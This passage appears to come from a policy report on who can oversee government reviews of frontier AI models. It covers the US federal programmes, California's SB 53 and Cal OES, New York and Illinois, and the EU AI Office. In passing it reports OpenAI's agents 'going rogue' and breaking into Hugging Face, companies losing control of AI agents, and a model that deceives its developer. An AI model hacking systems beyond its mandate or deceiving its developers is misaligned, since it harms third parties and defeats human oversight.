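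A developer also can't be relied on to represent the people its model might harm. If the developer and the agency agreed that a dangerous model was safe enough, neither would have a reason to tell the judge otherwise. An amicus would then have to argue for those people, and would need a right to appeal, which the FISC's amici don't have.

Secret interpretations of law may be harder to fix than errors of fact. AI laws are full of flexible terms, such as "material" risk and "appropriate" safeguards, and a court could stretch one of them as far as the FISC stretched "relevant". The D.C. Circuit also read its statute broadly in the Anthropic case, but it did so in public, so Henderson could publish a dissent, other developers know what the ruling means for their own contracts, and Congress can amend the law if it disagrees. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned Congress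 about a related problem in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026). When officials combine government secrecy with a company's trade secrets, he argued, neither plaintiffs nor independent auditors can find out how an AI system works.

A court could publish its reading of the law while keeping an AI model's weaknesses secret. The FISC has released many redacted opinions since 2013, which shows that judges can often separate legal reasoning from secret facts, though sometimes only after long delays. If the legal question depended on exactly what a model could do, the published version might be too heavily redacted for anyone to argue with.

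## What Congress and federal inspectors can see of reviews of frontier models

Congressional committees and inspectors general can, in principle, see most of the federal programme that reviews unreleased models. But the executive order that created the programme does not require anyone to tell them about it, and the White House offices that help run it have no inspector general. Congress has also passed no law about who should check the reviews. Because they rest on an executive order alone, the reviews are a good test of the claim, made by defenders of keeping AI safety information inside the executive branch, that subpoenas, inspectors general and lawsuits already provide enough oversight.

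### From required reports to voluntary testing

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing very large AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their training, how they protected the models and how the models performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

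CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A nondisclosure clause in such an agreement can't override a committee's subpoena or an inspector general's right of access. But if CAISI ignored a bad test result, an overseer might struggle to name a legal duty CAISI had broken.

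### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, to develop the classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The three agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework for reviews of those models lasting up to 30 days.

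The order's published text does not require anyone to inform a committee or an inspector general of anything. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue an agency merely for breaking it. The order did not give Congress an occasion to ask questions through the budget either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse on software flaws that the order directed it to set up.

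Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. It is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the government's index of withheld records. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*) that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" abilities or a national security risk. The government is supposed to keep each model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Those logs would be useful to an auditor, but officials from several offices take part in each review, so there may be no single file that records what they concluded and why.

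No committee is publicly known to have received the framework. In early August the White House would not tell Axios who had seen it, and in September the coalition of advocacy groups was still asking for Congress to have full access. Some members may have read it privately, but none has said so. There is better evidence that the companies at the August meeting saw the rules than that the committees overseeing the agencies applying them did.

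### CAISI's missing reports

Congress could once learn something about federal testing from CAISI's public reports. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause them. Gizmodo noted that the Journal's sources were unnamed, but other evidence supports the story. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations, as his office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

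The pause may have been only partial at first. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained more narrowly that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)).

CAISI is also a small and unsettled agency. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and its acting director also runs its parent institute, ABC News reported. Khanna (2026) complained that the department had ousted one director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next lasted a few months. If a committee asked what CAISI did with a test result from the spring, it might find that nobody now in charge had seen it. In June, some legislators tried to amend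 a bill before the House Science Committee to authorize more money for CAISI, but a procedural rule stopped their amendments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The June directive to Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department issued a separate directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. The directive took effect immediately. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it shut off both models for all users worldwide within hours.

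The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. On June 26 Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a defined group of trusted partners, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls entirely. By then the discovery that had caused concern was known as a narrow jailbreak. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talking to the administration. Five Democratic senators gave this chronology in a letter reproduced in Office of Senator Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They acknowledged that the security concerns may have been real.

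Congress has a stronger right to information about this episode than about most of the programme, because the department was using a power that Congress had delegated. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the department to give information it has obtained under the export rules to the committee with jurisdiction if either the chair or the ranking member asks, so the minority party can use this right alone. The right would probably cover whatever Anthropic told the department about the jailbreak, but it might not cover officials' own memos, which are more likely to show whether they were worried about safety or wanted to punish the company.

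In the Senate the right belongs to the leaders of the Banking Committee, and none of the five senators held either position.

### The senators' letter

The five senators were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. On August 3 they wrote to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff and two White House directors, and asked for a reply within 30 days. They asked nine questions, including which agencies and officials decide whether to restrict a model, under what law, and how they tell an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous ability. They also asked whether a company gets notice and an appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

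The senators also asked how officials record the model changes they informally ask a company to make, including when they mention export controls as the alternative. The answer is especially important to an auditor, because if an official makes such a request by telephone and the company complies, an inspector general may find no record of it.

It is striking that Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had to ask who was responsible for these decisions, although senators sometimes ask in public about things they already know in private. Even a complete answer would have told the senators only what the policy was. They needed the directive, the evidence of the jailbreak and the text of the framework to check whether officials had followed the policy, and they did not ask for any of these.

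It is unclear whether the administration replied. The letter cited no law requiring a reply, and the senators, who were in the minority, could not issue a subpoena. An old law entitles any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, to information from executive agencies on matters within their committee's jurisdiction. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce it. In 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to decide the question, but the legislators dropped their case before it ruled.

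### What companies have told committees

Much of what committees are known to have learned about frontier models in 2026 came from the developers. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave House Homeland Security Committee staff classified briefings on models that could find and exploit security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that OpenAI briefed several other committees the same week and that Anthropic regularly briefs congressional staff.

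On May 13 Anthropic returned to show members a live demonstration of its Mythos model. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee could not attend, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. The members who attended asked the company about government agencies: whether the government was using Mythos and where CISA stood.

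The subcommittee held a public hearing two days after Trump signed the executive order. Its Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, said the subcommittee would closely watch how CISA carried out its part. The transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the witnesses came from Google, the Frontier Model Forum, a software security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and that none came from the government.

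Briefings like these help legislators understand what the models can do and give a committee contacts it could later ask about unanswered filings. But the developer chooses what to show and can't tell members what happened to a report after an agency received it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump put a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, above the agencies to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and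 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

A few days earlier, Trump had announced that the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance. If the administration never stated its method, an overseer would find it hard to show that the monitoring had failed.

CISA is not on the task force, although the June order gives it a role in both the benchmark and the framework. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said CISA's absence could hamper the group's work with operators of critical infrastructure. It is also a problem for oversight, because the subcommittee that promised to watch CISA may be watching an agency that no longer takes part in the main decisions.

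### Who may examine each body

At least eight bodies take part in the federal reviews or the decisions around them, and responsibility for overseeing them is spread across Congress.

| Body | Part in the reviews | Main committees | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under agreements | House Science; Senate Commerce | Commerce |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Applies export controls | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Commerce |
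| NSA | Leads on the benchmark and decides which models it covers | Intelligence and Armed Services, in both chambers | Its own, and Defense |
| CISA | Shares in the benchmark and framework | House Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Treasury | Shares in both and leads the clearinghouse | House Financial Services; Senate Banking and Finance | Treasury |
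| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Its director leads the task force | Both Intelligence committees | Intelligence Community |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Helps to shape the framework and holds records on trusted partners | House Oversight and Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | None |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises on the benchmark and framework | House Science; Senate Commerce | None |

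The House Oversight Committee can investigate any subject, and the appropriations committees can question any agency they fund. Every other committee sees only part of the programme. Suppose that CAISI's analyst in the hypothetical case sent the memo to the NSA, and the NSA raised it with the national cyber director, who did nothing. The House Science Committee could ask about the filing and the Intelligence Committee could ask about the NSA's advice, but neither would be the obvious committee to question the director about the failure to act.

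Congress may have a stronger right to know about the NSA's classified benchmark than about any other part of the reviews. Testing by an intelligence agency is more likely than a company's filing to count as an intelligence activity that the president must report to the intelligence committees. The administration could argue that measuring a model's hacking skills is cybersecurity work rather than intelligence, and nobody has publicly tested whether the reporting requirement applies.

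Inspectors general can partly overcome this division by working together. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies, including the NSA and the Justice Department, to review President Bush's warrantless surveillance, and they published an unclassified report the next year. A similar review could follow one model from CAISI through the NSA to the Treasury, though the heads of the Defense, Treasury and Homeland Security departments could try to block parts of it.

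The 2008 review also shows that such work is limited when people decline to be interviewed, as several former officials did, including Andrew Card, Bush's former chief of staff.

### White House offices without an inspector general

No inspector general is responsible for finding out whether the national cyber director's office ignored a warning. The Commerce Department's inspector general could read any email the office sent to CAISI, and the Treasury Department's could read any sent to the Treasury, but neither could search the office's own files. It is less clear whether an inspector general oversees the task force. The intelligence community's inspector general oversees Clayton's work as director of national intelligence, but the White House could argue that Clayton leads the task force in a separate role, outside that oversight.

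GAO can examine White House offices and has reviewed the cyber director's work on national strategy, but it has trouble getting records when a president's closest advisers refuse to provide them. In 2001 it asked Vice President Dick Cheney for records of whom an energy task force had met, and it sued when he refused. A federal trial judge dismissed the case in 2002, holding that the Comptroller General had not suffered the kind of injury required to sue. The judge also noted that no committee had subpoenaed the records. GAO did not appeal. The ruling does not bind other judges, but a task force that includes the vice president and reports to the president could cite it as precedent for refusing GAO's requests.

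Staff turnover can also limit what Congress learns. Sean Cairncross, who helped shape the June order and received both Budd's letter and the five senators' letter, lost his post as national cyber director in November. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reports that his policy chief had joined OpenAI the month before and that other senior staff had already left. Committees can call former officials as witnesses, but a new director can truthfully say that they were not in office at the time.

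### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Warner is in line to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee and Thompson the House Homeland Security Committee. As chairs they could schedule hearings with government witnesses and, under their committees' rules, issue subpoenas. Next year Democrats on Thompson's committee could demand CISA's records on its staff cuts. In August they could only ask GAO to study the cuts, saying that Congress did not know enough about them (Geller (2026), in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

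Senators could also refuse to consider a nominee for national cyber director until the administration showed them the framework. A permanent director needs the Senate's consent, and Kirsten Davies, who replaced Cairncross, is only acting in the role.

Congressional committees can use the index in the Protect Democracy case to request specific records by date. It lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before Anthropic restored its selected partners' access to Mythos 5, so it may concern that decision. The only record the government listed on the programme's legal authority is a draft of an executive order from May.

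The election does not make subpoenas easier to enforce against the executive branch, and a court case could take up much of the time left in Trump's term. The Gang of Eight already had four members from each party, so Democrats gain little there. New access rights would need a law, and the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would each need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

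A Democratic chair may also be more interested in favouritism than in neglect, because a list of favoured companies would embarrass the president more than an unread report would. Protect Democracy asked for the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms of the clearinghouse. It did not ask for developers' safety reports or the agencies' replies, so the index doesn't show whether any reports went unanswered. A committee that wanted to find out would have to request every filing.

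## What overseers can see of state agencies in California and New York

An overseer in California knows which documents should exist, because SB 53 lists what developers must file and names the office that receives it. Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, must also report to legislators once a year, which the federal executive order does not require of any agency. But most of the act covers companies' duties to the state. It contains little about Cal OES's own duties, and almost nothing about the summaries in which a company would describe a dangerous model that it uses only internally. The State Auditor could provide much of the missing oversight, but only if someone requests an audit.

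### What Cal OES has to do with a filing

Most of the rules are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours. The developer can choose any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and the act doesn't require that agency to tell Cal OES. A county sheriff could therefore hold such a warning for two weeks before Cal OES heard of it, and an overseer who examined only Cal OES's files would not learn what the sheriff had done in the meantime.

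The act does not set a deadline for Cal OES to review an incident report, require it to reply, or give it the power to order a developer to change anything. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". The clause that lets Cal OES send incident reports to the Legislature does not mention these summaries. It does cover whistleblower reports and other recipients, such as the governor and the federal government. Before sending any report under the clause, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

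| Record | Must officials review it? | May they pass it to the Legislature? | Does an annual report cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incident report | Yes | Yes | Yes, once Cal OES has reviewed it |
| Incident report from the public | No, but Cal OES may | Yes | Yes, once Cal OES has reviewed it |
| Employee's whistleblower report | The act does not say | Yes | Yes, once the attorney general has reviewed it |
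| Summary of risk from internal use | The act does not say | The act does not say | No |

The rest of the act does not settle whether legislators may read the summaries. No clause forbids Cal OES from sharing them, so one could argue that it needs no special permission. The need-to-know rule and the bill's history suggest otherwise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the confidential summaries among several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. Another of those changes removed independent audits of developers, which would have started in 2030 and given overseers a second set of records to compare with the state's.

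The silence also affects enforcement, because Cal OES may be the only body that knows when a developer has broken the law by failing to send a required summary. The act does not expressly let Cal OES show the attorney general the summaries it does receive. The attorney general's lawyers could reasonably claim a need to know, but they would first have to find out that there was something to ask about.

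### The annual reports

The State of California's register lists an incident report from Cal OES every January from 2027 through 2038. The report must be anonymized and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those limits are sensible for a public document. But the act does not provide for a fuller confidential version, like the classified annexes congressional committees use, so legislators may get no more information than the public.

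The report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", so it could leave out incident reports that nobody had opened. A count of reports received would reveal any omissions, but the act does not require one.

Two other reports begin at about the same time. The attorney general must give legislators anonymized information about whistleblower reports from developers' employees, and the Department of Technology must advise them on whether the law still covers the right companies and models. None of these three reports has to cover the internal-use summaries, so Cal OES could leave every summary unread and still meet all of the act's reporting duties without revealing this.

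California could also receive fewer incident reports. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer can then follow those rules instead. They need not require developers to send anything to California, so incident reports could go only to a federal agency, which California's auditor and legislators cannot examine. Developers would still have to send Cal OES the summaries, because a different section requires them.

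SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A nondisclosure clause in a testing agreement with CAISI might therefore keep some test results out of a summary.

### What is known about filings and staff

Nobody outside the state government appears to know how many filings Cal OES has received or how many people read them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If an event that serious did not count, there may be very few incident reports, and the first annual report may have little to aggregate. A report of no incidents would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that there were none, that the definition excluded them, or that nobody had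 reviewed them yet.

Cal OES runs the filing portal through its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also helps local governments defend their networks. The centre's staff are probably well placed to understand a report about hacking, but less so one about biological weapons or a model that deceives its developer. The office now employs at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues. Another of the study's writers has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. The study, published in November 2026, treats how to sort incident reports by urgency as one of the choices California makes at the start of implementation, so the office's procedures may still be changing.

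The Assembly held an oversight hearing on SB 53 on October 27. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that members questioned company executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, promised a comprehensive package of bills in the next session. The hearing shows that legislators are interested in the law, but to check the agency's work, members would have to ask Cal OES itself how many summaries it holds, who has read them and what happened next.

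Attorney General Rob Bonta has been more active than any other state official. His office opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November Bonta sued, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Californians elect their attorney general separately, so Bonta does not need the governor's approval to sue. But he is overseeing a company rather than a state agency. His office usually represents state agencies in court, which makes it an awkward choice to investigate Cal OES.

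### The State Auditor and the Legislature

California's State Auditor has the strongest access right of anyone outside Cal OES. State law lets the auditor examine and copy any state agency's records, including correspondence, despite any other law, and an official who refuses commits a misdemeanor. The need-to-know rule in SB 53 probably would not override that right, since the act does not mention the auditor. The auditor's staff must keep confidential records secret but can publish findings that do not reveal them.

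In the hypothetical case of the unanswered warning, the auditor could read the developer's summary and the analyst's memo, then ask the head of Cal OES what happened. The analyst could also complain directly to the auditor under the state's whistleblower law, which covers gross incompetence as well as illegal acts.

In a December 2019 report, the auditor criticized Cal OES for giving counties too little help in protecting older and disabled people during disasters. An AI audit would need more technical knowledge, but many of its questions would still be ordinary ones, such as whether the office had done what it was supposed to do and could prove it.

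Most audits start with the Joint Legislative Audit Committee, which has seven members from each house. Any legislator can propose an audit, but the committee votes on whether to request it. The auditor can begin some work without that vote, mainly on agencies already classed as high-risk. The auditor has sufficient access, but legislators may not learn of a problem that would give them a reason to propose an audit. The annual report is unlikely to reveal that a summary went unread.

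Committees can also subpoena records and witnesses, usually with permission from their house's rules committee. In 2001 a state Senate committee investigating California's electricity crisis subpoenaed energy companies and voted to hold Enron in contempt for withholding documents. A committee could use the same power to get AI developers' own copies of their filings.

Party politics makes such a confrontation less likely in California than in Washington. Democrats have controlled both houses and the governorship since 2011, and Republicans have too few votes to order an audit or issue a subpoena. But Democrats disagree with one another about AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, and Wiener has since argued that Newsom was wrong to prefer a narrower law, Pho reported. Such rivalry could lead to an audit request, but less reliably than an opposition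 party would.

### What a California court could order

State courts are more willing than federal courts to hear a suit from someone whom an agency's neglect has not injured. In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), the California Supreme Court let a trade group challenge a city's plastic bag ban under environmental law. The court confirmed that people may sue to enforce an important public duty without showing a special interest. A Californian could probably ask a judge to order Cal OES to review an incident report or deliver its annual report, since the act requires both.

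The same lawsuit would fail for an internal-use summary, because the act does not require anyone to read one. A one-sentence amendment would create that duty.

The public-records exemption is also limited, because it covers the reports but not every document about them. As under the federal law, a requester could choose to ask for just the dates of filings and reviews. If officials refused, a judge would weigh the public interest on each side. The analyst's memo would be harder to get. In *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991), the California Supreme Court let Governor George Deukmejian withhold his appointment calendars to protect his decision-making. The case for protecting advice about a dangerous model is at least as strong.

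### An office inside the governor's office

Cal OES belongs to the governor's office, and the governor appoints and can replace its director. This lets the governor give orders quickly in an earthquake, but it is less reassuring for confidential filings, because the governor also has reasons to keep AI companies happy. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are in the state. Those companies and their employees pay a great deal of tax. There is no evidence that any governor has told Cal OES to ignore a filing, but a director who refused such an order would have little protection.

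Cal OES has its own auditors, but they are not independent of it. Its *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), a review of the office's internal controls, says the auditors send their audits to the two chief deputy directors, who enforce the recommendations. A federal inspector general, by contrast, also reports to Congress. If Cal OES's auditors found that a summary had sat unread for months, they might report it only to the officials responsible.

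The same review went to the Legislature and the State Auditor. It identifies only one risk to the office, the loss of experienced staff, and notes that nearly 38% of the workforce is 50 or older. It does not mention AI filings, which is not very surprising because the office signed it in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect. The next review, due at the end of 2027, will be better evidence of whether the office regards an unread warning as a risk.

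An independent commission is one alternative. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislators, examined a proposed ballot measure that would create a California AI Safety Commission, a new state body with authority over frontier AI companies. A governor would find it harder to quietly instruct such a commission. But the commission could also neglect a filing, so it would need an auditor, as Cal OES does.

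### Whether shutdown powers would add a check on the state

In September 2026, after the summer's hacks, Newsom issued an order asking a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. He also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws concerning people who inspect companies. One creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

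California released the recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set minimum standards for all AI developers and require independent testing of models during training, development and use. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

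The governor's office says that the state's Government Operations Agency developed the report and consulted both the four experts and Cal OES. Cal OES, which would receive the extra filings, therefore helped to shape the proposals. Johnson (2026), however, in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, described the recommendations as coming from a panel of experts.

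As the governor's office summarizes them, the recommendations contain no new check on the state. They would give officials more information and more power over developers, but would not require anyone to read the summaries, allow legislators to see them, or direct the State Auditor to review how officials use the shutdown power. That power would also make both neglect and misuse more serious. If it went to Cal OES, the head of that office could no longer excuse months of silence by claiming to lack authority. And a governor who disliked a company could threaten to shut down its model based on a file that no outsider could read.

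Independent testing would help indirectly. If an outside organization had also found that a model could break into well-defended networks, officials would find it harder to claim they had received no warning. This works only if the testers are allowed to tell someone other than the developer and the agency.

In October, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to a Politico report that Leathley cites. This would be closer to a real check, because officials would have to persuade a judge before they could stop a model, and the company could respond. It would restrain officials from misusing their power, but it wouldn't prevent them from neglecting their duties. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making its models harder to shut down.

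OpenAI, too, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face incident, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators will therefore probably reopen the law in January, when Cal OES's first report is due. That would be a convenient time to add duties for the state itself, though legislators will have seen at most one report on how Cal OES has performed.

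### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that they passed in 2026. The amended act resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well the state handles filings under the act.

New York differs from California mainly in which agency holds the information. The amendments create an office for AI in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department is used to examining companies and keeping their secrets, whereas Cal OES mostly prepares for disasters. The new office must issue annual reports and can make rules. It could set itself deadlines for reading filings without new legislation, but it could also relax them.

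New York's governor appoints the head of the department, with the state Senate's consent, and the state's inspector general, so the problem of independence is much the same. The state comptroller, who audits state agencies, is probably the better overseer. Voters elect the comptroller, who can begin an audit without a legislative committee's vote. New York's courts are less likely than California's to hear a case about a neglected warning, because they usually expect people who sue an agency to show that it has harmed them.

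Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three states, describes all of them as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois legislators choose the state's Auditor General for a ten-year term, by a three-fifths vote in each house. This gives the governor less control than in California, where the governor picks the auditor from three names supplied by the audit committee.

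With several states collecting reports from the same few companies, legislators could compare the states' counts. If New York counted six incidents in a year and California counted two, a California legislator could ask about the other four. Differences in the two laws' definitions might explain the gap, and anonymized totals would make it hard to tell which incidents were missing. But the gap would still give the audit committee a reason to order an audit.

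## What Parliament, auditors and courts can see of the AI Office's files

The AI Office receives fuller filings than Cal OES does, and EU law gives the European Parliament, the European Ombudsman, the Court of Auditors and the EU's judges ways to find out what the office does with them. Most of these predate the AI Act and apply to everything the European Commission does. But none of these bodies has to inspect the office's files regularly, and the Act sets no deadline for the office to read or answer what developers send. The oversight bodies' known work on AI has mostly concerned staff numbers, the drafting of rules and access to policy documents, rather than how the office handled a particular filing.

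### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office has its own name and director, but it is not an independent agency. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats any mention of the office as a mention of the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* notes. This helps overseers, because any right to question or inspect the Commission also covers the office. It also means that the office's director takes instructions from superiors in the Commission. DG CNECT, the department that houses the office, also promotes Europe's AI industry, so the same managers may have to weigh a warning about a European company against their hopes for the company.

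Developers that have signed the code of practice send the office their Model Reports and the underlying safety frameworks. The Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to send incident reports, whether or not it has signed the code.

Until August 2026 the office depended on developers' goodwill for anything more. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its models, while Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about Mythos. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can now fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission demand as much access to a model as the developer's own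 employees have, including to the source code, the weights and the computers that run it.

The same regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging of what officials do with the model. This keeps the developer from learning which weaknesses the evaluators are looking for. But it also removes a record that an overseer could have compared with the Commission's own, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep a log instead.

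### The confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets, national security, classified information and the conduct of investigations and audits. It does not mention Parliament, the Ombudsman or the Court of Auditors, so it neither grants them access to the AI Office's files nor expressly denies it. Their access rights come from the EU treaties, which rank above the Act, but the Commission could still cite Article 78 when it sets conditions on who reads a file and where.

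The article also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but an auditor who arrives two years after a warning might find that officials have deleted it, unless other record-keeping rules required them to keep it.

### Questions and hearings

Any member of the European Parliament can put a written question to the Commission, which the treaties oblige it to answer. The answers are public, so they suit figures better than confidential details. When Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked whether the EU had enough experts to enforce its rules on advanced models, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its safety unit. A member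 could also ask for figures that would reveal no trade secrets, such as how many Model Reports the office has received, how many its staff have read, and how long the oldest unread one has waited.

Parliament's committees can also summon the Commission to hearings. Under Parliament's current agreement with the Commission, commissioners must attend when invited unless they have a good reason not to. If a committee does not insist on a commissioner, a senior official must come instead.

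Parliament cannot compel a company to attend. On May 6, 2026, its internal market committee debated the cybersecurity risks of models like Mythos, and Anthropic declined to take part, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, described the powers the Commission would gain in August, including the power to restrict a model's availability in extreme cases. Members asked about attacks on hospitals and banks, Chinese open-source models and whether Europe could build its own. Agence Europe reported no questions about what the office already knew or had done about Mythos.

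### Parliament's access to confidential files

Parliament relies on a framework agreement with the Commission to see the files themselves. The two institutions replaced the 2010 version this year. The European Parliament (2026) approved the new text in March, and a register kept by the European Commission (2026) lists the final agreement under May 12.

Annex II, which the European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026) reproduces, requires the Commission to forward confidential information that Parliament needs for its work, whether or not Parliament has asked for it. The annex covers any written or oral information, whoever produced it. In the case of the unanswered warning, it would therefore cover both the analyst's memo and the developer's filing. It has no general exception for internal advice comparable to the American deliberative process privilege.

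Under this procedure, only Parliament's president, its two leadership bodies, the chairs of the committees concerned and the leaders of certain delegations to international conferences may request confidential information. Ordinary members can't. Parliament's political groups share out the committee chairs roughly by size, so a critic of the Commission may chair the relevant committee, but a minority on a committee can't make its own request.

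Most filings would probably count as "sensitive non-classified" information, the annex's term for unclassified material that the law protects, such as business secrets. The Commission sends this information encrypted, and members and staff may read it if they need to know it. Members must read information classified as confidential or above in a secure room without telephones or copying machines. Parliament needs the Commission's consent to publish either kind, even if the information shows that the Commission failed to answer a warning.

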